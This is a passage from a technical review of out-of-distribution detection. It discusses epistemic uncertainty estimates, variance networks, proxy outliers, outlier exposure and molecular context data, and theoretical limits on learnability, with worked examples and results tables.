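Each substitute dataset made the model look most certain on that dataset's own subject. Adding data from more subjects usually made the model's certainty more even across subjects, but it was still very uneven with one combination of three.

Their alternative is to use no data and treat all weights as equally uncertain, which reduces the formula to the squared length of g. In the newsgroup test, this gave ratios between 0.75 and 1.25 and ranked inputs more accurately than any single-subject substitute did. A representative sample of all four areas gave even ratios more consistently. When the training data are available, ignoring them can make the estimate less accurate. On a nonlinear regression problem, the no-data estimate had a correlation of 0.73 with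 a careful estimate of the true posterior variance, compared with 0.93 for a Laplace approximation that used the training data.

### Does more familiar data make detection worse?

Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty is the wrong quantity for out-of-distribution detection, however well a method estimates it. Training on more in-distribution data narrows the posterior over a model's weights. With unlimited data, no epistemic uncertainty would remain, yet unfamiliar inputs would still exist. A detector based on this uncertainty would therefore get worse as the designer collected more in-distribution data.

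One experiment used features from a network trained on ImageNet and fitted a last layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, with a Laplace approximation for that layer's weights. With more training data, the posterior narrowed and out-of-distribution detection got worse, approaching the performance of a network with a single fixed setting of its weights.

The argument holds only if familiar data can determine every weight that matters. In the earlier example with two features, the variance at (1, 2) never drops below 4 because the training examples provide no information about the second weight. The GP behaves similarly. With ℓ = 1 and a noise variance of 1, increasing the number of observations at 0 from 1 to 1,000 reduces the variance there from 0.5 to 0.001, but reduces the variance at distance 2 only from 0.99 to 0.98. The contrast between familiar and unfamiliar inputs therefore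 increases.

Even when the variance shrinks everywhere, the outcome depends on the score. Li and colleagues' maps of this experiment show the highest class probability, which reflects both epistemic uncertainty and how strongly the average model favours a class. For two classes, if the score in favour of one has mean m and variance v, the average probability of that class is approximately

1/(1 + exp(−m/√(1 + πv/8)))

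Suppose m is 3 for a familiar image and 4 for an unfamiliar one that happens to look very much like a dog.

| | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| Little training data: variance | 0.5 | 20 |
| Little training data: class probability | 94% | 79% |
| 100 times as much: variance | 0.005 | 0.2 |
| 100 times as much: class probability | 95% | 98% |

With little data, the class probability and the variance both correctly rank the unfamiliar image as more uncertain than the familiar one. With 100 times as much data, the class probability ranks the unfamiliar image as less uncertain, but the variance is still 40 times higher for that image. A narrower posterior therefore doesn't necessarily harm a detector that uses only the variance.

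Raina and Schmah (2025) found the opposite trend with small training sets in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*. They trained a Bayesian neural network on 500 to 5,000 handwritten digits and scored inputs by mutual information, a measure of how much networks drawn from the posterior disagree about the class. The table shows AUROC in per cent. Omniglot contains handwritten characters from 50 alphabets.

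| Training digits | FashionMNIST | Omniglot | KMNIST | NotMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 81.6 | 93.9 | 86.1 | 85.2 |
| 1,000 | 84.0 | 95.3 | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| 5,000 | 93.8 | 99.5 | 95.1 | 92.9 |

Detection improved on all four datasets as Raina and Schmah enlarged the training set. They trained the whole network each time, so more digits could also improve its features, whereas Li and colleagues kept the features fixed. The two results are compatible if better features at first help detection more than the narrowing posterior hurts it. Raina and Schmah stopped at 5,000 digits, less than a tenth of the MNIST training set, so their results don't rule out a decline with more data.

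Isolating epistemic uncertainty doesn't always help, though. In Raina and Schmah's experiment with 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and a pretrained network, mutual information had an AUROC of only 56.4% on pictures of textures. With the same Bayesian network, the entropy of the averaged class probabilities, which includes both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, had an AUROC of 96.9%.

### Epistemic uncertainty is not a distance

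Grünefeld and colleagues argue instead that a detector may score poorly because the test does not suit epistemic uncertainty, rather than because the estimate is bad. Epistemic uncertainty depends on which settings of the weights remain plausible, so it is not guaranteed to increase with distance from the training data.

A linear classifier, for example, can't be very uncertain far from its decision boundary. Suppose the score for one class is wx and, given the data, w has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2. At x = 1, the class probability is about 73%, with a standard deviation of roughly 4 percentage points. At x = 10, the score's standard deviation is ten times as large, but nearly every plausible w gives a probability above 99%, so the standard deviation of the probability is only about 0.2 percentage points. If all the training data were near x = 1, an input at x = 10 would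 be highly unusual, yet the plausible classifiers would all give it nearly the same probability.

A designer who wants the variance to measure distance can define it that way. The surrogate of Bafna and colleagues, intended for optimisation rather than anomaly detection, makes the epistemic variance from each observation proportional to the squared distance from it. With a proportionality constant of 1, a noise-free observation at 0 gives a variance of 9 at position 3 and 36 at position 6, whereas the variance of the GP with ℓ = 1 levels off near 1. But the surrogate treats neighbouring observations as independent, so ten observations at 0 reduce its variance at 3 from 9 to 0.9. The GP's variance there would stay close to 1, because repeating an observation in one place adds almost no information about distant inputs.

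Wizgall and colleagues used wine data to test the difference between distance and epistemic uncertainty. They kept the real chemical measurements of white wines but replaced the quality ratings with noisy values of a function drawn from a known prior. Because they knew the prior, they could calculate the true posterior variance at any input, which is impossible with real ratings. They then trained 19 methods on white wine and used each method's estimate of epistemic uncertainty to separate red wine from held-out white wine.

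This was easy at first because red wines are chemically very different from white ones. The researchers therefore selected red and white wines with the same distribution of Mahalanobis distances from the training data, which left an average of 134 wines of each colour. The table shows the AUROC before and after this matching.

| Score | All wines | Matched for distance |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 | 0.537 |
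| Gaussian process | 0.979 | 0.566 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.933 | 0.424 |
| Last-layer Laplace with spectral normalisation | 0.982 | 0.580 |
| True posterior variance | 0.986 | 0.643 |
| Classifier trained on both colours | 0.997 | 0.954 |

The true posterior variance can be calculated exactly only in the runs whose ratings followed a Gaussian process. In those runs, the matched red wines had a median variance 1.36 times that of the matched white wines (range 1.22 to 1.60 across runs). The red wines had unusual combinations of measurements, notably less sulphur dioxide together with higher acidity and pH, although they were no farther from the centre of the training data than the white wines.

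For a simpler example, suppose the training data are noise-free observations at −3 and 3. An input at 0 is at their mean, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero. But the variance of a GP with ℓ = 1 is almost 1 there, because there are no observations nearby.

On the wine data, epistemic uncertainty contained information that this distance misses, but even a perfect estimate of it would have been a poor detector. The true posterior variance put more than a third of the matched pairs in the wrong order, while the classifier trained on both colours got about 95% right. The chemical measurements clearly distinguish the two colours, but most of that difference has little bearing on how uncertain the synthetic quality rating is.

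Good detection didn't imply good estimation of the variance either. The ensemble was the best detector on the matched wines, but within white wine its correlation with the true variance, after accounting for distance, was 0.37, compared with 0.84 for the Gaussian process. Wizgall and colleagues caution that the test covers a single shift and few matched wines. The true variance also depends on the prior that generated the ratings, so a different prior could have given a different ratio.

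### Variance networks fitted after training

Some detectors learn the variance directly. The designer freezes a trained network f and fits a second network to predict how large its errors are. Bramlage and Curio (2025) describe such a method, IO-CUE, in *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks*. The second network receives both the input x and the prediction f(x), and learns a variance v by minimising

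(y − f(x))²/(2v) + ½ ln v

For a single example, this loss is smallest when v equals the squared error. If the first network is off by 2, the best variance is 4, and if it is off by 0.1, the best variance is 0.01. The variance network therefore learns to predict high variance only if the fitting data include large errors, and familiar inputs that the first network handles well provide few of them.

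Bramlage and Curio tested this on a network that estimates the distance to every point in a photograph of a room. They fitted the variance network to about 3,000 images, a tenth of the original training set. To simulate a mild shift, they flipped test photographs horizontally, which leaves colours and textures unchanged. IO-CUE reached an AUROC of 0.79 on the flipped photographs. BayesCap, an earlier method that uses only the prediction, reached 0.70, and an ensemble of five networks reached 0.97.

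Bramlage and Curio then added random blur and colour changes to the fitting images. Neither alteration involves flipping, but they report a marked improvement for both IO-CUE and BayesCap, on the flipped rooms and also on ApolloScape, a set of street scenes. In another experiment, fitting on flipped images of rooms improved detection of the street scenes, even though the two look nothing alike. The AUROC rose from about 0.5 to 0.9 for a small variance network and from about 0.6 to 0.99 for a large one.

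Their explanation is that the variance network learns to recognise faulty predictions. Altered images cause the first network to produce distorted depth maps, and other unfamiliar images may cause similar distortions. To check this, they gave the variance network a clean photograph together with the depth map that the first network had produced from an altered copy. Its uncertainty still tended to be higher for alterations that caused larger errors. They also trained four versions of the first network, each to handle a different alteration. For every version, the variance network was worst at detecting the alteration that version had been trained to handle, apparently because it was responding to the quality of the predictions rather than to the alterations themselves.

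This suggests that the fitting data need to produce a variety of errors. An anomaly could still go undetected if it leads to a plausible but wrong depth map, because nothing in the prediction would indicate a fault. Adding more images doesn't necessarily help. When Bramlage and Curio increased the fitting set from a tenth of the training data to all of it, with flipping applied throughout, the predicted size of the errors became more accurate, but the ranking of images by error got worse.

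## What can stand in for the missing anomalies?

IO-CUE used blurred and recoloured photographs as proxy outliers, which helped it detect flipped rooms and street scenes. Making or borrowing such data always means guessing how future anomalies will differ from the training data, and a wrong guess can give worse results than using no proxy outliers.

A one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows how much can depend on the guess. Familiar inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar inputs follow one centred on 2, both with variance 1. By Bayes' rule, the best detector ranks inputs by

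p(x | OOD) / p(x)

where p(x) is the density of familiar inputs. The designer can estimate the denominator from the training data but needs proxies for the numerator. For these two bell curves, the AUROC depends on the proxies as follows.

| Proxy outliers | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (the score is the distance from 0) | 0.86 |
| Centred on 2, like the real anomalies | 0.92 |
| Centred on −2 | 0.08 |
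| Half centred on 2, half on −2 | 0.86 |

Proxies on the wrong side make the detector rank most pairs in the wrong order. Placing proxies on both sides avoids this, but then the detector does no better than it would without them.

### Random points in a box

The simplest proxies use only the training data. Drawing each column of a table uniformly from its training range produces unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as a patient aged 25 who has smoked for 40 years. Some points also land among the real data, where they raise the model's uncertainty on familiar inputs.

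Cinquin and colleagues used the Halton sequence for their covariance calculation. This low-discrepancy sequence spreads its points evenly by assigning a prime number to each column. For the prime 2, the values are 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8 and so on, so new values keep falling into the gaps between old ones. For the prime 3, they start with 1/3, 2/3 and 1/9.

This works well with a few columns but not with the 784 pixels of a small picture. The last two pixels get the primes 5,987 and 6,007, so their values initially rise by 1/5987 and 1/6007 with each point. Over the first 5,986 points, the two values never differ by more than 0.004, so no picture has one of these pixels dark and the other bright. Software can scramble the sequence to break up this pattern, but a few thousand points still leave nearly all of the space empty.

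Uniform random draws have the same problem. The squared distance between two images of static averages about 131, as mentioned earlier, and hardly varies from pair to pair. The squared difference at one pixel has variance 7/180, so the sum over 784 pixels has a standard deviation of only 5.5. The distance is therefore about 11.4, with a standard deviation of 0.24, so almost every pair of random images is between 10.5 and 12.4 apart.

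Noise is also far from real pictures. If a picture has pixel values a₁ to a₇₈₄, its expected squared distance from a random image is the sum of 1/12 + (aⱼ − ½)² over all pixels.

| Picture | Typical distance from a random image |
|---|---|
| Mid-grey everywhere | 8.1 |
| Half black and half mid-grey, roughly like a garment on a black background | 12.8 |
| Only black and white pixels, like an idealised digit | 16.2 |

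A random image has less than a 1 in 10¹⁰⁵ chance of being within a distance of 5 of any given picture. Turning 25 black pixels white moves a picture by that distance.

Random images are also easy to recognise. Their average brightness is always close to 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and they all have the same grainy texture. That texture may let a network learn to assign high uncertainty to noise while remaining confident about real pictures.

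### Plain and shuffled images

Images built from training pixels have more realistic colours, but the single-colour images that Rudner and colleagues used offer little variety. With 256 brightness levels, only 256 different greyscale images are possible. Clothing pictures contain a lot of black background, so many of the images made from them are completely black. There are about 16.8 million possible colour versions, but none contains an edge. These images could represent the blank frames from a covered camera lens, but for any anomaly that has a shape, the designer has to hope that uncertainty about blank images carries over.

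Shuffling pixels across a batch, which Cinquin and Bamler tested, keeps the range of values at each position but destroys the relationships between positions. Suppose ten neighbouring pixels in the training images are always either all black or all white, equally often. After shuffling, all ten match in only one image in 512 on average. This method assumes that anomalies are ordinary pixels in a disorderly arrangement. An anomalous digit would still have smooth strokes and a clean background, so a network trained to be uncertain about disorder may be confident about it.

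### Altered training examples

Proxies made by altering whole training examples start closer to the real data. Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*, add random noise to the training inputs and train the network to give a broad distribution of outputs for the noisy inputs. The method relies on the network staying uncertain farther from the training data once it has learned to be uncertain just outside it.

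The amount of noise matters. Suppose again that all the clothing is at 0 on a line and the handwritten 7 is at 3.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Perturbed inputs within 0.5 of the clothing | Perturbed inputs at least 3 away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 68% | almost none |
| 1 | 38% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 13% | 32% |

If the noise is small, most of the perturbed inputs are still clothing, and the network learns to assign high uncertainty to inputs that should get low uncertainty. Adding a lot of noise moves many of the points as far as the 7 but spreads them thinly.

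Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel moves a 784-pixel image by a Euclidean distance of about 2.8, so the result is never very close to the original. But the noise typically moves a picture of a garment by only about 0.1 along the straight line between it and any particular digit. The perturbed images are therefore grainy pictures of clothing that hardly approach the digits.

Other alterations, called augmentations when used to enlarge a training set, keep real edges and textures. Cutting a picture of a pullover into quarters and swapping them around produces an image with realistic fabric that isn't a pullover. The designer has to know which alterations change what the picture shows. A mirrored shirt is still a shirt, so using it as a proxy would cause false alarms. Li and colleagues argue that many users would rather have a model that copes with noisy images or scans from a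 new hospital than one that flags them. In that case, the altered images belong in the training set with their original labels.

Perturbed inputs have a different use in detectors based on generative models, which estimate how probable a whole input is. Such a model may give digits a higher probability than the clothing it was trained on, partly because large plain backgrounds are easy to predict. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, train a second model on copies of the training inputs in which they have randomly replaced some of the pixels. They then score an input by the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. Suppose the models give these values:

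| Input | Main model | Background model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garment | −1,500 | −1,900 | 400 |
| Digit | −600 | −550 | −50 |

Used alone, the main model scores the digit as more familiar than a garment. Both models predict the plain background well, so subtracting one score from the other largely cancels its effect. The remaining difference is mostly the main model's advantage on garments, which is large because the second model was trained only on damaged ones.

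The background model takes the place of p(x | OOD) in the ratio at the start of this section. If the designer replaces too few pixels, the background model also learns what garments look like, and the difference shrinks. If the designer replaces too many, the model learns only noise and no longer cancels the background.

### Outliers made from features

Proxies can be feature vectors instead of images. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes VOS as fitting a distribution to the features of each class and sampling outliers from the regions where that distribution has low probability. A later, non-parametric method does the same without assuming a particular shape for the distribution.

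Outliers of this kind tend to lie close to the familiar data. Suppose the features of a class follow a Gaussian in 512 dimensions with variance 1 in each. A typical draw lies 22.6 from the mean, and the least probable of 10,000 draws lies only about 25 from it. Training on such points can therefore give the classifier a tight boundary without requiring a designer to imagine what an anomaly looks like.

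These outliers are limited because they vary only in features the network already computes. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, and its features for cats and dogs overlapped heavily. A synthetic outlier placed outside the cluster of cat features therefore doesn't help detect dogs whose features fall inside it. Some synthetic feature vectors may also not correspond to any possible image.

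### Outlier exposure

Borrowing real data avoids the artificial look of generated proxies. The best-known method is outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. The network trains on labelled familiar examples (x, y) and unlabelled outliers x′ at the same time, and minimises

E[−log p(y | x)] + α E[−(1/K) Σₖ log p(k | x′)]

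where K is the number of classes and α sets the weight of the outliers. The second term is smallest when all classes are equally probable. With ten classes, its minimum is 2.30. If the network gives an outlier a 91% probability of being trousers and 1% for each other class, the term rises to 4.15.

This resembles the penalty on context images with imaginary labels, but it acts on each outlier separately. It uses no prior distribution over functions and no kernel to specify how similar the outputs at two outliers should be.

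Designers usually choose a large, varied collection, hoping it will teach the network a general rule. For language, *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of C4, a huge collection of web text, and notes that outliers fully representative of later anomalies are hard to find. For images, Rudner and colleagues suggest ImageNet, a small but diverse set such as CIFAR-100, or any unlabelled data related to the task. *GAFD-CC* (2025), which proposes a detector that needs no such data, objects that outlier exposure depends on how representative the collection is and can favour the types of anomaly in that collection.

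Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outliers from TIN-597, a set of natural photographs. Training with the outliers improved detection on most of the test sets with new classes, but not on MNIST digits, which look very different from natural photographs.

A large collection may also contain familiar things. Suppose trousers are r times as common among the outliers as in the training data. For a picture of trousers, one part of the objective favours the correct label and the other favours equal probabilities. With α = 1, the best compromise is to give trousers a probability of

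(1 + r/K) / (1 + r)

| r, with ten classes | Best probability for trousers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 85% |
| 1 | 55% |

Removing every familiar image from the outliers creates a different problem, because the network can then learn to tell the two collections apart by superficial differences. If all the clothing pictures come from one studio and all the outliers come from the web, the network could separate them by lighting and remain confident about a price tag photographed in the studio. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes this as overfitting to the covariate shift between datasets. It uses the SCOOD benchmark, whose unlabelled outlier set includes some familiar examples, so a method has to separate images by content rather than source.

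### Libraries of molecules

Drug discovery is unusually well suited to borrowed context data. Laboratory measurements are expensive, so labelled datasets are small and cover only the kinds of molecules that chemists have chosen to test. But millions of unlabelled molecular structures are available.

In *Drug Discovery under Covariate Shift with Domain-Informed Prior Distributions over Functions*, Klarner, Rudner and colleagues (2023) used two million molecules from ZINC, a database of commercially available compounds, as context data. Their method, Q-SAVI, trains a network to predict whether a molecule acts against malaria parasites and pushes it towards high uncertainty on the ZINC molecules. They split the labelled data, 849 active and 7,301 inactive molecules, into training and test sets in four ways. The table shows the area under the curve for ranking active molecules above inactive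 ones, using one of two standard molecule encodings.

| How test molecules differ from training molecules | Ordinary network | Ensemble | Q-SAVI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters chosen to be as different as possible | 0.574 | 0.589 | 0.606 |
| Different molecular weight | 0.614 | 0.644 | 0.650 |
| Different core structure | 0.625 | 0.679 | 0.657 |
| Random split | 0.720 | 0.720 | 0.708 |

Q-SAVI outperformed the other methods under the two strongest shifts, but not when the test molecules resembled the training molecules. These figures measure predictions of drug activity, not detection of unfamiliar molecules. Q-SAVI also differs from the other methods in its Bayesian training, so its advantage can't be attributed to the context data alone.

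A library is useful only if its entries have the same format as the model's inputs. Klarner and colleagues couldn't use ZINC with data from the drug company Merck because Merck had released anonymised descriptors instead of molecular structures. They trained on the three of Merck's 15 datasets with the strongest distribution shift and used molecules from the others as context. Q-SAVI had a lower error than an ordinary network on all three.

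In *Robust Molecular Property Prediction via Densifying Scarce Labeled Data*, Kim, Willette and colleagues (2025) used the same leftover molecules as context data to extend the region in which the network makes predictions, rather than to make it uncertain there. Their method blends the features of a training molecule with those of several context molecules and trains the network to predict the training molecule's label from the blend. One version had a lower error than Q-SAVI in five of six comparisons. On one dataset the mean squared error fell from 1.33 to 0.98.

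The gain depended heavily on how the network learned to blend, and good context data were not enough by themselves. The full method trains the blending step separately, using further unlabelled molecules with random numbers as labels. On the HIV protease data, the best versions had errors of 0.36 to 0.39. Without the separate training, Kim and colleagues got errors of about 1.0 to 1.2, whether or not they included context molecules.

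### Unlabelled data from deployment

Inputs that a deployed system has already received come from the right source, and collecting them requires no guess about what anomalies look like. But most of these inputs are usually familiar. If 5% of the incoming pictures are anomalies and the rest are ordinary clothing, r in the formula above is 0.95, and treating the whole stream as outliers would reduce the best probability for a normal garment to 56%. The designer has to separate the anomalies first, which is the original problem, or use a method that tolerates the mixture. The stream also contains only the kinds of anomaly that have already arrived.

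If people label the anomalies in the stream, the designer can add them to the classifier as an extra class. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) does this for a plant disease classifier and treats the result as a kind of upper bound, because the method requires knowing the anomalies at training time.

Unlabelled test inputs seem to have helped in one study of molecular design. In *Context-Guided Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Molecular and Protein Design*, Klarner, Rudner and colleagues (2024) used a generator that produces new molecules and a guidance network that predicts their properties and steers the generator towards good ones. If the guidance network is overconfident about unfamiliar molecules, it steers the generator towards false hits. The researchers therefore trained the guidance network to be uncertain about context molecules and to predict the average training label for them.

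In one experiment, Klarner and colleagues used a complete list of 34,071 molecules made of up to 11 benzene rings to compare two context sets. One contained the 8,677 molecules with fewer than 11 rings. The other contained all 17,098 molecules outside the training set, including the unlabelled test molecules. They concluded that the most relevant molecules, which only the larger set included, were a key reason for the method's success. But the larger set also had almost twice as many molecules, which could explain some of the difference.

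### Near or far?

Proxies that are very different from the training data can be too easy to teach a detector much. *AP-OOD* trains a detector that computes a squared distance d² between a text and the familiar data, and converts it to a probability exp(−d²) that the text is familiar. Each proxy outlier adds −log(1 − exp(−d²)) to the loss. The slope of this term determines how strongly training pushes the outlier away. The slope approaches zero as d² grows, so an outlier that is already far away has little effect on training.

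| Squared distance d² | Loss from the outlier | Strength of the push |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.35 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |

An outlier that the detector already places at a distance of 10 has almost no effect, so adding thousands more like it would barely change the boundary. One at 0.1 has a strong effect, but if the network can't distinguish it from valid text, training pushes valid text away too. Similarly, for a classifier trained with outlier exposure, an outlier with the same features as a pair of trousers has the same effect as a picture of trousers included among the outliers by mistake.

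Li and colleagues used a small classifier to demonstrate the weakness of distant proxies. They trained it to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and added an "unseen" class made up of cups and skyscrapers. The classifier assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the unseen class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. It had not been trained to distinguish porcupines from other small animals.

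Nearby proxies can reduce accuracy even when they contain no familiar classes. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with outlier exposure, accuracy fell on the ordinary test set and fell by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar classes. Li and colleagues attribute this to training the network to be uncertain about a large and varied set of images. An altered photograph of a dog may resemble the outliers more than it resembles the original training pictures, although the correct label is still "dog".

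The 2024 molecular design study compares near and far proxies most directly. Klarner and colleagues started with 500,000 context molecules from ZINC and selected the 10% most similar to the training data, the 10% least similar, and random subsets. The table gives the predicted binding strength of the best new molecules for three target proteins, on a scale where 1 corresponds to the best molecule in a held-out set.

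| Context molecules | PARP1 | FA7 | 5HT1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary weight decay) | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| All 500,000 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 50,000 most similar | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| 50,000 at random | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| 50,000 least similar | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| 5,000 at random | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.30 |

The nearest tenth worked about as well as the whole collection. The farthest tenth did worse than a random tenth, though on 5HT1B that difference is within the variation between runs. For two of the proteins, even the farthest tenth was much better than no context data.

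Variety mattered as well as nearness. With 5,000 random molecules, most of the benefit disappeared. But reducing the number of molecules per training step from 128 to 16 lowered the PARP1 score only from 0.66 to 0.65, because each step still drew from the full collection. A designer with limited computing power can therefore use small batches if the full collection is large. Returns diminish beyond a certain size, and a different library of 665,000 molecules gave only small further gains.

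These results support using near proxies for a task in which the generator stays fairly close to the training data. They don't show that near proxies would be better for detecting something completely different. They also don't cover proxies that are almost indistinguishable from valid inputs, since even the "near" molecules had an average similarity of only 0.42 (on a scale from 0 to 1) to their closest training molecule, compared with 0.31 for the "far" ones. Klarner and colleagues also tuned the method on labelled molecules with better properties than any in the training set, which a designer without examples from the target region couldn't do.

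Distant outliers can also be used to make nearer ones. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes *MixOE*, a method that blends familiar examples with outliers and trains the network to be less confident about the blends. A picture that is 70% coat and 30% gravel is closer to the clothing data than a picture of gravel. The proportions determine how close, and a blend that is 99% coat is still a coat. Blending also can't create a kind of object that neither collection contains.

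It is hard to tell how well proxies at one distance prepare a detector for anomalies at another if the same datasets are used for training and testing. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) therefore trains on far outliers when the test anomalies are near, and on near outliers when they are far. However, the near group often contains fewer datasets and examples, so a difference between the two directions could reflect pool size as well as distance. Separating the two effects would require training pools of equal size, like the nearest and farthest tenths of the ZINC molecules.

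## Can a choice be checked without seeing any anomalies?

No check can show that a reference or context set will work for every possible anomaly, because any detector that accepts some inputs will miss anomalies that fall in the region it accepts. For example, if a detector accepts 95% of normal inputs and an anomaly source produces only inputs in the accepted region, the detector flags none of them.

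Designers can also choose among infinitely many regions that contain 95% of a distribution, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. If normal inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, a detector could accept everything between −1.96 and 1.96, everything above −1.64, or everything except values within 0.06 of the centre. Only the third option catches anomalies at 0, and only the first catches anomalies at 3.

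One detector is better than another if it accepts the same normal inputs but only part of the surrounding empty space that the other accepts, because it then catches every anomaly the other catches. This suggests choosing a detector that accepts 95% of normal inputs within the smallest possible region, but the designer needs a way to measure the region's size.

### Choosing a background

A background measure assigns a size to every region of the input space. On a line, the usual measure is length. The smallest region that contains 95% of normal inputs is where those inputs are densest relative to the background. A detector that flags low-density inputs therefore compares normal data with a background, even if its designer never deliberately chose one.

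Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005) treat this comparison as a classification problem in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*. They start from the idea that anomalies are not concentrated anywhere. A classifier learns to separate normal examples from points drawn from the background. If a share 1/(1 + ρ) of the examples are normal and the rest are background, the best classifier accepts an input exactly when its density relative to the background is above ρ. Their companion paper, *Density Level Detection is Classification*, used this idea to build an anomaly detector from a support vector machine, a standard type of classifier.

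A designer can check a choice without any anomalies by comparing detectors that have the same false-alarm rate. The best one flags the most background points, though the result depends on which background is used.

Suppose a shop sells square scarves with sides of up to 1 metre, and the side length x has density 2x. Small scarves are rare, so a detector that flags the lowest densities flags scarves with short sides. If the shop records the area u = x² instead, the density becomes

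2x / (du/dx) = 2x / 2x = 1

Every area is equally common, so no scarf looks unusual. If the shop records v = x⁴ instead, the density becomes 1/(2x²), and large scarves look the rarest. The scarves are the same in all three cases, and the designer knows the density exactly.

The table compares two detectors that each flag 5% of normal scarves. It shows the share of background points that each one flags.

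| Background is uniform in | Flagging sides below 0.22 | Flagging sides above 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| Side length, x | 22% | 2.5% |
| Area, x² | 5% | 5% |
| Square of the area, x⁴ | 0.25% | 9.8% |

The check prefers the first detector with one background and the second with another.

The same problem arises in many dimensions. Le Lan and Dinh describe an invertible transformation that makes the density uniform for any distribution with a positive density on a convex region (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points). Detectors that flag inputs whose log-density is far from the average, rather than ranking by density, also fail after this transformation, because every input then has the average log-density.

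Le Lan and Dinh argue that, with unlimited data, a detector's result should not depend on how the input is recorded. Dividing the data density by an explicit background density removes this dependence. If the background is uniform in side length, the ratio for a scarf of side x is 2x whether the shop records side or area, because switching between them multiplies both densities by the same factor. But the background then serves as proxy outliers, so the designer still has to guess what anomalies look like.

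### Which assumptions give a guarantee?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) use learning theory to study when a detector trained only on normal data is certain to improve with more data. Their paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extends their 2022 conference paper. They consider many possible pairs of a normal source and an anomaly source, and call detection learnable if a single algorithm gets close to the lowest achievable error on every pair as the data grow, at a rate that holds for all pairs.

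If the list includes every possible pair, no algorithm can do this, because the sources in some pairs overlap. Suppose normal inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and anomalies are uniform between 0.9 and 1.9. The detector should accept inputs between 0.9 and 1 if anomalies make up less than half of all inputs, and otherwise flag them. Normal examples contain no information about that proportion.

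Fang and colleagues prove that, even when normal and anomalous data don't overlap, detection is learnable for detectors built from fully connected networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are too many possible images for it to help in practice. Without further assumptions, only inputs already in the training set are safe to accept.

Fang and colleagues also study the case with a limited number of possible normal distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when, for each of these distributions, a single detector is close to optimal on normal inputs and on every permitted anomaly source. A designer therefore has to narrow down the possible anomalies until one detector can handle them all. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect an algorithm to work in every case.

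Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider a weaker guarantee, under which the detector becomes accurate with enough data but nobody can say in advance how much it needs. They show that ruling out overlap doesn't ensure even this, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. They then add further assumptions.

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Does the detector eventually become accurate? | Is there a limit on the data needed? |
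|---|---|---|
| None | Not guaranteed | No |
| Anomalies are more than a distance τ from the normal region | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a bounded size |
| All normal sources, or all anomaly sources, have smooth densities | Yes | Yes, if the normal region has a bounded size |
| The normal region is convex | Not guaranteed in two or more dimensions | No |
| The normal region is convex and normal inputs have a density | Yes | No |

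Their general method accepts an input only if no anomaly source consistent with the assumptions and the training data could have produced it. With a minimum distance τ, this means accepting everything within τ of a training example, which is a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1 and a threshold of τ. This detector never accepts an anomaly, and its false alarms become rarer as the reference set grows.

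The amount of data needed can be very large. If normal inputs lie on a line segment 10 units long and τ = 1, then 74 examples are enough to keep the expected false-alarm rate below 5%, whatever the distribution. For a table with ten columns, each with a range of 10 units, the same calculation gives about 74 billion examples if distance is the largest difference in any column.

If the method assumes that the normal region is convex, it accepts everything between training examples. With training data at −3 and 3, for example, it accepts an input at 0. This is correct if the region really is convex, but the method will miss any anomalies in the gap.

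Normal data can't confirm the crucial assumption in these guarantees. For example, the distance τ describes where anomalies can occur. A designer who sets it too high will accept some anomalies and can't detect the mistake from the reference set.

### Validation likelihood

Designers often choose settings by how well the model predicts held-out normal data. Rudner and colleagues chose their context distribution this way, and in their experiments the criterion probably favoured context data that was better for detecting anomalies. Replacing plain-coloured images with KMNIST raised the clothing classifier's accuracy from 93.1% to 93.5% and slightly improved its calibration. Replacing them with CIFAR-100 had a similar effect on the CIFAR-10 classifier. Both changes also improved detection.

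Cinquin and Bamler's results suggest the opposite. When they trained GFSVI on images of clothing, the average log-likelihood on test images was −0.260 with noise as context and −0.294 with KMNIST. These values correspond to typical probabilities for the correct class of about 77% and 75%. A designer choosing by log-likelihood would reject KMNIST, although it was far better for detection.

The table shows the same rule applied to all three context sets, using log-likelihoods on test images. These should be close to the log-likelihoods on validation images from the same source.

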